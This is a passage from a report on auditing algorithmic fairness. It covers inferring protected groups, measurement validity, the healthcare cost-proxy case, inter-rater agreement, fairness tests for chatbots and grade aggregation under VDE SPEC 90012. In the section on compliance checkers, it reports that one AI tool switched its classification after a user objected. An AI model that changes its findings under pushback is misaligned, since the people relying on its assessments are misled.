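| Threshold from cities without clustering (step 5 left out) | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| Threshold calculated for each city | 6.2% | 43.8% |
| *Merit and geography estimated, as in a real audit* | | |
| Threshold from cities without clustering (step 5 left out) | 9.2% | 27.4% |
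| Threshold calculated for each city | 3.4% | 22.4% |

The aim was to flag 5 percent of fair cities. The borrowed threshold fails because legitimate clusters sometimes overlap with the protected group's neighbourhoods by chance, which raises the score of a fair system. Larger samples help only a little, since surveying more residents doesn't change where the clusters are. When 400, 800 and 1,600 residents were surveyed, the borrowed threshold wrongly flagged 25.0, 21.0 and 17.8 percent of fair cities, respectively.

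A regulator using the borrowed threshold of 0.0441 as a single published pass mark would have failed a fair simulated city and passed an unfair one. City A was fair and scored 0.0468, below its own threshold of 0.0508. City B was unfair and scored 0.0405, above its own threshold of 0.0396. Jafta and colleagues chose these two cities to illustrate the problem, so the rates in the table are better evidence of how often it happens.

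The second step gives the regulator a lot of power. When the fair world allowed finer variation between areas, the test flagged 14.6 percent of unfair cities, down from 46.6 percent, because the model treated much of the real disparity as legitimate. Data can't determine how much variation to allow. A company that chose the setting after seeing the outcomes could probably get the verdict it wanted.

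Jafta and colleagues write that the simulations show why each step is needed, but they measured error rates only with the second and fifth steps left out. The full protocol also misses almost four in five unfair cities under realistic conditions, and they accept that not flagging a system is weak evidence that it is fair. They argue more convincingly against borrowed thresholds than for this particular score.

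The impact ratio has a related weakness, because it depends on base rates. A lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would fail a pass mark of 0.80 if 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other would repay, but would pass easily if the two rates were equal.

### When nobody recorded the groups

All these tests require knowing which group each person belongs to, and organisations often don't record it. Under the 1978 guidelines, US employers had to keep such records for hiring. If an employer kept none and employed few people from a group relative to the labour market, the agencies could infer adverse impact from the missing data. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the EEOC voted in December 2026 to stop collecting yearly counts of large companies' workers by race and sex. Investigators used those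 counts to decide where to look, but auditors couldn't calculate selection rates from them because they covered employees, not applicants.

The most direct solution is to ask people, but answers are usually voluntary, and people who were turned down may be less willing to reply. Suppose 90 percent of the approved applicants in groups A and B answer, but only half of the rejected ones do. The measured approval rates become 64 and 44 percent, and the ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.68 with no change in the tool. Asking everyone at the time of application avoids this distortion.

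An auditor can also ask a third party that already holds ethnicity data, such as a statistics office, to match the applicants to its records and return only totals for each group, so the lender never learns any individual's ethnicity. Matching errors make the totals less accurate, and people missing from the records may differ from the rest.

The remaining option is inference. In the United States, a common method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

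P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 30 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70 percent are white, and Black people are three times as likely as white people to live in the applicant's area. The probability that the applicant is Black is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56 percent.

Auditors can use such probabilities by thresholding or weighting. With thresholding, they assign each person to one group, for instance by counting everyone above 50 percent as Black. With weighting, they count each person partly in each group, so this applicant's outcome gets a weight of 0.56 in the Black group and 0.44 in the white group. Chen, Kallus and Mao (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, compared the two methods in simulations and on public mortgage data, inferring race from location. Thresholding generally overstated the gap between groups, by an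 amount that varied strongly with the cutoff, while weighting tended to understate it.

An invented example shows how large these errors can be. A city has two neighbourhoods of equal size. Group B makes up 80 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second, and everyone else belongs to group A. The auditor knows only where each applicant lives.

| How the tool decides | True approval rates, A and B | Estimate by weighting | Estimate by thresholding |
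|---|---|---|---|
| By group: 50% of A and 30% of B in both neighbourhoods | 50% and 30% (ratio 0.60) | 44% and 36% (ratio 0.83) | 46% and 34% (ratio 0.74) |
| By neighbourhood: 30% of the first and 50% of the second | 46% and 34% (ratio 0.74) | 46% and 34% (ratio 0.74) | 50% and 30% (ratio 0.60) |

In the first row, the tool discriminates directly but passes the four-fifths rule when approval rates are estimated by weighting. Each neighbourhood's approval rate combines both groups, and weighting applies that combined rate to everyone who lives there. In the second row, weighting gives exactly the right answer, because group makes no difference among people in the same neighbourhood. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) identifies this as the assumption behind the standard methods, which require race to be unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname,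 address and other recorded details. This assumption is unlikely to hold, and it fails when a tool discriminates directly, which an audit should catch.

The same paper proposes a different assumption, that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and area. In the first row, suppose the auditor also knows surnames, and that in one neighbourhood 90 percent of people with certain surnames belong to group B, compared with 10 percent of people with certain others. The tool would approve 32 percent of the first set and 48 percent of the second. Dividing this 16-point difference in approval by the 80-point difference in membership gives a gap of 20 points between the groups, which is correct. The estimate would be wrong if the tool reacted to the surnames themselves.

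Companies already use inferred race. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a working system that keeps BISG's probabilities instead of assigning people to categories. It cites evidence that assigning categories introduces more error. The limitations it lists include narrow racial categories, accuracy that varies with age, and bias in the resulting disparity estimates. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) reports that BISG outperforms earlier methods but still gives biased estimates, partly because race, location and lending decisions depend on one another.

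A larger sample doesn't remove this kind of bias. With a million applicants, the weighted ratio in the first row would still be 0.83, and the auditor would be more confident in it. A better check is to ask a random sample of applicants for their ethnicity. For those who answer, the auditor can then compare the gap calculated from their answers with the inferred gap.

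## Whether a metric measures what it claims to measure

A precise result doesn't help an auditor who is measuring the wrong thing. Social scientists have worked on this problem for decades, because intelligence, social class and political ideology are no easier to observe than fairness. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied social scientists' methods to computer systems.

### Constructs and measurement models

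Jacobs and Wallach call an abstract property such as fairness a construct. To infer a construct from observations, researchers need a measurement model, which is a set of assumptions about how the two are related. The simplest model uses one quantity to represent the whole construct, such as income for socioeconomic status. That model would assign a low socioeconomic status to a wealthy artist with a low income.

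Other assumptions concern errors in the observations. Even a measurement of height contains some error:

ĥ = h + ε

Here h is the person's true height, ĥ is the reading and ε is the error. If the errors are random, the average of many readings comes close to the true height. If the heights come from dating profiles, averaging doesn't help, because people overstate their height and men do so more than women. Comparing the sexes would then exaggerate the difference in height.

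The lender's ratio of 0.84 also depends on a measurement model, which assumes that discrimination appears as a gap in approval rates and that the lender recorded applicants' sex correctly. Untested assumptions like these can do harm. Jacobs and Wallach describe how the British benefits system Universal Credit added up the wages that reached a claimant's account within a one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

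### Seven kinds of validity

Construct validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven kinds. Most of the audit examples here are invented.

| Kind of validity | Question for the auditor | Example of a problem in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A lender gets an A for its fairness metrics although women pass its screening at 60 percent of the rate for men |
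| Content | Does the measure cover the whole property and nothing else? | A fairness score covers approvals but not interest rates |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same property? | A tool gets a good bias score, but paired test applications show that it treats women worse |
| Discriminant | Does it vary with something it shouldn't measure? | A score for offensive language rises when people write in a minority dialect |
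| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the auditor didn't use to build it? | A score for medical need doesn't predict how ill patients are |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded expectations about the property? | Lenders with better scores for preventing bias have no smaller gaps between groups |
| Consequential | What happens once people use the score? | A lender raises its approval ratio by giving people loans they can't afford |

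Content validity is especially difficult for fairness because people disagree about what fairness is. Some research traditions require a single agreed definition before anyone measures a construct. Jacobs and Wallach consider this impractical and ask only that researchers state which definition they use. The measure must then include everything relevant under that definition. COMPAS did not meet this requirement because it counted arrests, including those of innocent people, instead of crimes.

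Comparing COMPAS with a second program might not reveal this flaw. If the second program also relied on arrests, the two programs' scores would probably agree, and an auditor could mistake the agreement for convergent validity. The comparison is useful only if somebody has already validated the other measure.

Stępień, Janik and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Polarization Is It?*, found problems with discriminant validity in scores of political polarisation on social networks. In simulations, they held a minority community's size, internal connections and initial leanings constant and varied the majority around it. Several of the minority's scores changed anyway, partly because members of the majority influence the minority's opinions. Minorities also tended to score as more polarised than equivalent majorities, and none of the measures passed every check that applied to it. A critic could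 reply that the majority's influence really does make the minority more or less polarised, so the score should change. Stępień and colleagues acknowledge that calling this unfair depends on an assumption about which communities should be comparable.

Jacobs and Wallach apply the same framework to the conflict between fairness formulas. In their view, people who argue over error rates and predictive parity have different ideas of what fairness is, and putting the argument in mathematical terms hides a choice about values from the people that choice affects most. They add that any metric based only on equal rates leaves out parts of fairness, such as remedying historical injustice. An auditor can use the framework to show that a metric fails to capture the idea of fairness its users had in mind, but not to settle which idea is right.

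### When cost stood in for medical need

The best-known failure of this kind involves American healthcare. Health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, tools of this type assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

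The researchers obtained risk scores, medical records and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration. For those above the 55th percentile, the software prompted their doctors to consider the programme.

At the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3 percent more than the white patients' average of 3.8. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate the effect on access, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without this gap, replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients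 among those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Without using race, the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and the health systems treated this cost as a measure of need. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Likely reasons, according to the study, include difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. The lower spending made Black patients look healthier than they were.

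### Why a check on cost would have missed the disparity

An auditor who compared predicted and actual costs separately by race would probably have passed the software, because it was roughly calibrated for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Suppose the software predicts that two patients will each cost $10,000, and both do. One has three chronic illnesses and sees specialists regularly, while the other has four but often can't get to the clinic. Both predictions are correct, but they don't show that the second patient needs more help, and a more accurate model of cost wouldn't fix that.

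The fault appears only when the auditor compares the scores with a measure of health, which is a test of predictive validity. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on the same kinds of data, changing only the outcome that each one predicted. These are the results for patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores:

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
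|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and sick ones, and a developer could have defended choosing any of them. But the last model selected nearly twice the proportion of Black patients as the first.

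Human review corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who joined the programme. If the health system had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 percent. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised it to 26.9 percent. An audit criterion that required only that a doctor make the final decision would therefore have been falsely reassuring.

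The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried predicting an index that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

The number of chronic illnesses is also an imperfect measure. People who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses, so the count may understate the needs of patients the software already overlooked. It also doesn't show who would benefit most from extra care, which is what the health systems wanted to know. Still, it reflects medical need much better than spending does, and blood test results supported the same conclusion.

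### Whether two assessors reach the same result

A measure also has to be reliable. Jacobs and Wallach focus on whether repeated measurements agree over time. They cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A statistical model based on students' test results scored him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A teacher's ability is very unlikely to change that much, so the model was probably measuring something else.

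They leave out agreement between assessors because it matters less for purely quantitative methods. It matters a great deal for audits, where people often have to judge whether a document is adequate or a risk acceptable. The simplest measure is the percentage of identical scores, but assessors who guess will sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of identical scores and p_e is the share expected by chance. For the first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, two researchers gave the same yes-or-no score in 85.2 percent of 1,000 cases, and kappa was 0.67. These figures imply that chance would have produced agreement in about 55 percent of cases, and that the researchers achieved about two thirds of the agreement possible beyond that.

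Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that can handle more than two assessors. On both scales, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff advises against relying on data with an alpha below 0.67.

Few studies have measured how closely assessors agree on tasks resembling an ethics audit. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers scored how developers report their evaluations of social impact. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), legal experts judged whether fictional AI systems complied with articles of the EU's AI Act. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) compares two assessors' scores for security controls. In *PrinciplismQA* (2025), clinicians graded language models' answers to questions of medical ethics, and in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026),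 experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health.

| Study | Assessors | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* | Pairs from a team of 16 | Alpha 0.75 for reports at release, 0.83 for later reports |
| *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* | 2 | Kappa 0.67 |
| *PrinciplismQA* | 3 | Intraclass correlation, a similar measure, 0.67 |
| Marino and colleagues | 3 for each system, from a team of 6 | Alpha 0.65 |
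| *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* | 2 | Kappa 0.58 or 0.73, depending on the weighting |
| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | 3 | Alpha below 0.67 for every factor, and below 0 for four of them |

Agreement was highest in a study where assessors looked for information in published reports, and lowest where assessors judged how safely an AI system had responded to a person in distress, though the statistics and tasks differ too much for an exact ranking. None of these studies tested VDE's VCIO standard or Brown and colleagues' relevancy matrix, so it is unknown how consistently auditors would apply either.

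### What the assessors disagreed about

In the study by Marino and colleagues, two of the six legal experts account for much of the disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 5, one tended to score about 0.9 points too low and the other 0.6 points too high. Leaving both out raises alpha, a measure of agreement, from 0.65 to 0.79. The largest disagreement was over whether a credit-scoring system complied with the article on risk management. One expert gave it a 1, meaning that compliance was very unlikely, and the other two who scored it gave it a 5, so a real lender's result could depend on which lawyer it hired.

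The mental health experts disagreed more fundamentally because they followed different clinical approaches. When one gave a high score, the others tended to give low ones, and they disagreed most about the cases with the highest stakes. Averaging their scores helped very little. For one factor, whether the system kept proper boundaries and gave ethical disclaimers, the reliability of the three experts' average was only 0.22. Averaging such scores treats a disagreement over principles as random error and hides it from the audit's readers.

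The two assessors scored the security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. Their scores were identical in only 60 percent of 30 cases, but within one level of each other in 97 percent. Kappa is 0.58 with linear weights, which count a one-level disagreement as a third of the worst possible disagreement, and 0.73 with quadratic weights, which count it as a ninth. *EEFA* (2026), a proposed method for evaluating the ethics of AI agents, sets a target of 0.70 for a reliability test that nobody has yet run. The security assessors' scores would meet that target with quadratic weights but not with linear weights.

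The two scores differed mainly on controls that a document described but that left no file to inspect, such as a security scan with no sign that anything enforced it. In unclear cases, the lower score was used. These disagreements support the VCIO approach of tying grades to evidence that an assessor can check, though easily checked evidence may be a poor measure of the property itself.

Training assessors can also improve agreement. In *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, six raters used a medical research checklist called PROBAST. "Bias" here means flaws that distort a study's results, but applying a general checklist to a prediction model resembles an audit. When the raters had only the published instructions, their agreement ranged from 0.07 to 0.54 on a scale similar to kappa. After tailored training, it ranged from 0.29 to 0.78. The raters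 assessed different studies before and after the training, so some of the gain may have come from easier cases.

### Using AI as the assessor

Language models can also score compliance. Marino and colleagues gave ten of them the same documents as the legal experts. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score in 113 of 120 cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.86. Another model, o3 mini, scored higher than the median in 54 percent of cases and lower in only 2 percent, so it would tend to make companies look more compliant than they are. The median smooths out individual experts' quirks, which makes it easier to agree with than a single expert, so the high kappa doesn't show that Gemini was more reliable than the lawyers. The documents were fictional excerpts written by another language model, and real files may be harder to judge.

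Tools already on the market are less consistent. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 online tools that help companies work out their duties under the Act. One conversational tool answered the same prompt incorrectly when it ran on GPT-4o and correctly when it ran on GPT-5. In another exchange, a checker classified a system as prohibited, then changed the result to high-risk after the user objected. Some tools also produce a compliance score from the company's own answers to a questionnaire, so a system can have a score that looks like a measurement without having passed any test. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) proposes judging language models that act as assessors by Jacobs and Wallach's criteria, like any other measuring instrument.

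### Testing systems that generate text

Fairness is harder to measure in a chatbot than in a loan tool. A loan tool approves or rejects each applicant, so an auditor can compare approval rates between groups. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and the harm may lie in its tone, a stereotype or advice it leaves out.

In a name-substitution test, the auditor sends the same request many times and changes only a name or another sign of group membership. For example, the auditor might ask for a job reference for Thomas and then for Fatima. Because everything else is the same, a consistent difference must come from the name. The auditor still has to score the text, and *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) analyses a common method that uses a second model to rate how positive each response is. In the paper's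 example, a chatbot completes a sentence about a friend 50 times with the friend as a baker and 50 times with the friend as an accountant, and the metric is the distance between the two sets of ratings. This method can miss patronising praise, since a reference that calls Fatima "wonderfully cheerful" and one that calls Thomas "an excellent analyst" are both positive.

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with answers that a computer can mark. A question might describe a man and a woman who both applied for a loan and ask which of them is bad with money. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and the score is how often the model picks the stereotype instead. Benchmarks are inexpensive and make it easy to compare models. However, Truong and colleagues cite a critique of one benchmark with a question about an exchange student's fondness for Norwegian salmon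 and choice of after-school activities, where it is hard to see whom a wrong answer would harm.

The third method is to analyse real conversations, which show what people ask and what they receive. The auditor often doesn't know users' sex or ethnicity, though, and different groups may ask about different things. Suppose a lender's chatbot should tell borrowers in difficulty about a payment break, but only if they are eligible. These are invented results for 100 women and 100 men:

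| Borrowers told about the payment break | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 54 of 60 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Not eligible | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Overall, the chatbot tells women about the break more often than it tells men, but it treats women and men with the same eligibility alike. A simple count of conversations would show a 16-point difference, while a name-substitution test would probably show none.

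### Whether benchmark scores predict unequal treatment

Evidence suggests that a good benchmark score is a poor guide to behaviour in more realistic tasks. In a 2025 study, Kristian Lum and colleagues took standard tests of gender stereotypes about occupations, in which a model predicts a single word, and compared the scores with bias in longer texts, such as bedtime stories and exercises for people learning English. The two were not significantly correlated, and the standard tests were no better than chance at identifying the model that was least biased in the longer texts. The researchers designed the tasks themselves, so the study doesn't show how models treat actual users, but tests that fail to predict bias in these texts are unlikely to predict it in conversations about subjects such as debt.

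Auditors could instead have an AI system write test conversations, but they would need a way to confirm that these are realistic. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three language models judged such conversations. They agreed fairly well on how far the tested model had shown behaviours such as flattering the user (alpha 0.63 to 0.75), but their agreement on whether the scenario was realistic was close to chance (alpha −0.04 to 0.15). Their realism scores therefore give an auditor almost no assurance that the results would carry over to real use.

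Different tests of the same property can also be impossible to compare. Truong and colleagues examined three popular metrics for stereotypes: one counts words that set a marginalised group apart, one compares how positive two sets of responses are, and one looks up the emotional associations of individual words. The metrics use different scales, and none has a threshold for an acceptable result. An auditor could choose whichever one makes a product look best and still claim to have measured stereotyping.

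### Defining unfairness before building a test

Truong and colleagues think many of these tests fail because their designers move straight from a vague concern to a formula. They propose first breaking unfairness down into three parts. The designer identifies the harm or benefit at stake, then the morally decisive factors, which can justify different treatment, and finally the morally arbitrary factors, which can't. Under the principle of fair equality of chances, people who are alike in the decisive factors should have the same prospects, whatever their arbitrary ones:

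F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

Here b is the harm or benefit, d is a person's level on the decisive factors, s and s′ are any two sets of arbitrary factors, and F is the distribution of b. In the payment break example, b is whether the borrower is told about the break, d is eligibility and s is the borrower's sex. The chatbot satisfies the principle because it tells 90 percent of eligible borrowers and 10 percent of ineligible borrowers about the break, whether they are women or men.

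The standard fairness formulas are special cases of this principle. If the benefit is a loan and the auditor treats everyone as equally deserving, the principle requires equal approval rates, which is demographic parity. If what applicants deserve depends on whether they would repay, it requires equalised odds. The formulas still conflict, but the principle turns the conflict into a question that people without mathematical training can discuss, namely which differences between applicants should count.

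In the framework's terms, none of the three stereotype metrics allows for any decisive factor, so they count every difference between groups against the model. This assumption is reasonable for race but less obviously so for occupation, which two of the metrics also cover. A story about a janitor's day may reasonably differ in mood from one about an office worker's, but if the janitor is always "miserable" and the office worker always "confident", many readers would see a stereotype. The designer has to decide how much of the difference the job can justify, and Truong and colleagues want that decision made explicit.

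Truong and colleagues also want designers to set a threshold for each use. Offensive content in 1 percent of responses might be tolerable in a general assistant but not in a mental health service. The framework has limits, which they partly concede. It doesn't settle which factors are arbitrary, and arbitrary factors can overlap with fair ones. A paid subscription may seem a fair reason for better service, but it also excludes poorer users. Truong and colleagues use the framework to criticise existing metrics but haven't yet shown that tests built with it predict unfair treatment any better.

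### Political neutrality

Governments and developers have recently started wanting to test AI models for political neutrality, which people disagree about at least as much as they do about fairness. In July 2025, US President Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring the language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma the models must not favour. The order contains no test, and its choice of example is political, since a supporter of such policies would not call them a dogma.

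Developers have published more specific definitions. In October 2025, OpenAI described a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political positions. A language model checks each answer for five faults: stating a political opinion as its own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing to answer without good reason. A month later, Anthropic published a test that uses pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as requests for essays for and against a policy. A model grades whether the two responses are equally helpful.

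OpenAI also applied its method to real ChatGPT conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of responses showed signs of political bias. That rate covers all responses, and most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1 percent of responses were political, an overall rate of 0.01 percent would mean that one in a hundred political responses was biased. A rate for political conversations alone would be more informative.

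The paired test has a problem with content validity because it rewards equal treatment even when the evidence for two political claims is not equally strong. A model that defends a true claim and a false one with the same confidence would look even-handed while misleading users who ask about the false one. In Truong and colleagues' terms, the designer has to decide whether the strength of the evidence is a morally decisive factor. The executive order requires both truth and neutrality, so a developer needs to settle this question for cases where the two conflict.

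A test of political balance also depends on which sides it compares, since a model can be balanced between American Democrats and Republicans and still favour one party in a country where the political centre lies elsewhere. If a language model does the grading, it may share the slant it is supposed to detect. Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that true political neutrality is impossible for an AI system, and that developers should aim for approximations suited to each use. If they are right, an auditor can report that a model treated particular opposing requests alike, but can't certify it as neutral.

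## Combining many measurements into a grade

An assessor who follows VDE SPEC 90012 gives up to twelve letter grades for fairness alone, but most readers want one. Whoever combines them has to decide whether a good grade can make up for a bad one.

### Averages and minimum requirements

In its 2020 report, the AI Ethics Impact Group compared two rules for combining measurements into a grade. One is to average them, as with school marks, where a D in one maths test and a B in another make a C. The other is to set minimum requirements, as with water quality ratings, where a bad phosphate level lowers the rating however good the salt level is.

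Averaging assumes that a high score on one indicator can compensate for a low score on another. It also requires converting grades to numbers, which means deciding how much worse an F is than a B. Setting a minimum for every indicator assumes that each one is indispensable. Neither assumption always holds. For example, excellent documentation doesn't make up for never testing a loan tool, but one datasheet with too little detail does little to undermine an otherwise careful assessment.

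The group recommended minimum requirements because it considered every indicator necessary. Checking for biases, for example, has no effect if the developer does nothing about them. Because a developer with a B overall would gain nothing by improving a single indicator, the group suggested adding a plus sign to the grade of a system with enough better results. In a footnote, the group also allowed that some indicators might compensate for others, which fits poorly with its argument that all of them are necessary.

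### How the 2022 standard calculates a grade

When Hauschke and Hildebrandt turned the scheme into VDE SPEC 90012, they switched to averaging. Each letter has a score, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G. The assessor averages the scores of the indicators under a criterion, rounds the result and converts it back to a letter. Halves round towards the worse grade, so an A and a B average to a B. The assessor then averages the criteria in the same way to grade the value.

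A negative anchor is an indicator that serves as a necessary condition, so a G on it gives the whole criterion a G. A positive anchor is a sufficient condition, so an A on it gives the whole criterion an A unless a negative anchor gets a G. Assessors leave out skippable indicators that don't apply, such as privacy questions about a system that collects no personal data. The older rule, that the lowest grade counts, now applies only when a system has several datasets or models that earn different grades on an indicator.

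Suppose a criterion has four indicators, graded A, A, B and F.

| Rule | Calculation | Grade for the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum requirements, if the lowest grade counts | F is the lowest | F |
| Rounded average | (0 + 0 + 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.5, rounded to 2 | C |
| Rounded average, with the F on a negative anchor | Only a G triggers the anchor, so still 1.5 | C |
| Rounded average, with one A on a positive anchor | The anchor overrides the rest | A |

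If the F were a G, the ordinary average would be 1.75, still a C. But if the indicator were a negative anchor, the G would lower the criterion to a G. Dropping from A to F on that indicator lowers the criterion by two grades, and dropping one step further, to G, lowers it by another four.

Averaging reduces the effect of even that failure at the next level, which has no anchors. If a value's three criteria are graded G, A and A, their average is 2 and the value receives a C, although the developer failed something the standard treats as necessary.

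Averaging in two stages also gives the indicators unequal weights. The three fairness criteria count equally, but the one on development has seven indicators, the one on working conditions has two and the one on ecology has three. Apart from rounding, the indicator on fairness metrics (F1.5) therefore makes up 1/21 of the fairness grade, and the one on renewable energy 1/9. If no outside workers labelled the data, the assessor can skip one of the two indicators on working conditions, and the other then counts for 1/3.

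A developer could therefore have no fairness metrics and still get a high grade for fairness. It would get a G for F1.5, which is not an anchor. It could get at most a B for its analysis of biases in the data, because an A there requires a fairness metric. With As on everything else, it would earn at least a B for the criterion and an A for fairness. (The standard tells assessors to round "to the next integer". If that means always rounding up, the final grade is a B.) Under the simplest version of the 2020 rule, where the lowest grade counts, this developer would get a G.

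The standard's chapter on aggregation gives no reason for the change. One likely reason is that strict minimums would make good grades very rare. If a developer has a 90 percent chance of a B or better on each of twelve indicators, and the results are independent, its chance of a B or better on all twelve is only 28 percent. Averaging also gives credit for improvements that wouldn't count under a minimum rule. But the necessary conditions of 2020 are still necessary, and a buyer who sees only the A can't tell which of them the developer missed.

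### The AI Ethics Label

The grades were meant for a label that buyers could read at a glance, like a refrigerator's energy efficiency label. The AI Ethics Impact Group's version grades six values separately from A to G: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. There is no overall grade, so an A for sustainability can't offset an F for privacy. The 2022 standard weakened this protection by moving sustainability into fairness, where the two offset each other.

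The group imagined purchasing departments filtering product catalogues by grade. It had not settled who should award the grades, but its first idea was to require an independent assessment for an A, B, C or D and let manufacturers declare an E, F or G themselves. This makes sense, since few companies would falsely claim a low grade.

The label doesn't show which grades are good enough. The project's leader, Sebastian Hallensleben, said this depends on the application and on political decisions (Strehlitz, 2022, *Trust in AI*, in VDE's magazine). The 2020 report proposed a tool to help lawmakers set the required level for each purpose.

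### The risk matrix

A risk matrix that Krafft and Zweig proposed in 2019 classifies uses of AI rather than products along two axes. The horizontal axis is the intensity of potential harm, which covers effects on fundamental rights, the number of people affected and effects on society as a whole. The vertical axis is how much people depend on the decision. Dependence is lower if a human acts on the system's output, if people can switch to another provider, and if they can challenge a decision and get it corrected in time.

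The same recommendation algorithm can score very differently on the matrix depending on its use. Choosing clothing adverts scores low on both axes, choosing job adverts scores higher, and deciding who gets access to medicines or therapies scores near the top.

The AI Ethics Impact Group warns against measuring harm by multiplying damage by probability, which is how Hasan and colleagues rank harms. The group argues that this would equate leaving home without an umbrella before a storm with a nuclear accident, even though some damage is too great to accept, however unlikely it is.

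| Class | Kind of use | What the group recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Very little potential for damage, which the group expects of most systems | No ethics rating, but a later check in doubtful cases |
| 1 | Damage potential above a first threshold | Outsiders can test the system as a black box, and the operator explains its role in the decision |
| 2 | More harm or dependence | The operator discloses the input data to an audience the regulator chooses, and others can verify its quality claims |
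| 3 | Very high potential damage, or use without people's knowledge or against their expectations | Only decisions that humans can understand, with everything open to checks by experts |
| 4 | Damage potential too high to accept, as with autonomous weapons | No AI |

The class then determines the grades a system needs. In the group's example, a class 2 system must have at least a B for every value, so five As and a C would not be enough. Regulators could also require more privacy in medicine and more transparency elsewhere. The report leaves regulators to assign uses to classes and doesn't give required grades for the other classes. A loan tool would probably belong in class 2 or 3, because a refusal can do serious harm and the group names the financial market as one that people can't easily opt out of.

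### Can a grade be independent of the use?

The group separates the label from the matrix because nobody can write requirements for every possible use. If the grade doesn't depend on the use, an assessor can finish before anyone buys the product. For example, the group says a tool that predicts whether convicted criminals will reoffend should get the same rating whether courts and parole boards use it or a probation service uses it to plan help after release.

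Which group a risk tool's errors harm can depend on how the tool is used. A false high-risk label harms a prisoner in a parole hearing, but when the tool is used to plan support, a false low-risk label does the harm because the person misses out. In ProPublica's figures, COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher risk more often, and white defendants as lower risk more often. With the same error rates, it would disadvantage Black people in parole hearings and white people in the allocation of support, so no single grade for the size or direction of its bias would suit both uses.

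The 2022 standard avoids this problem only because its fairness indicators don't grade disparities, but many of its questions still depend on the system's purpose. An assessor can't judge whether a developer identified every target group without knowing whom the system is for, and the first reliability indicator is whether the developer has defined the system's intended conditions and uses.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt claim only that the description is independent of the risk the product poses, which is easier to defend. A grade can leave out how much is at stake because a regulator can add that later with the matrix. But the grade must account for what the system is for, so a buyer who puts a graded product to a new use needs a new fairness assessment.

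### A single number for fairness

Other researchers have tried to reduce fairness to one number. Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, start with a Bias Index for each protected attribute, such as sex or race:

BI_i = √( Σ_j (M_ij − M′_j)² / n )

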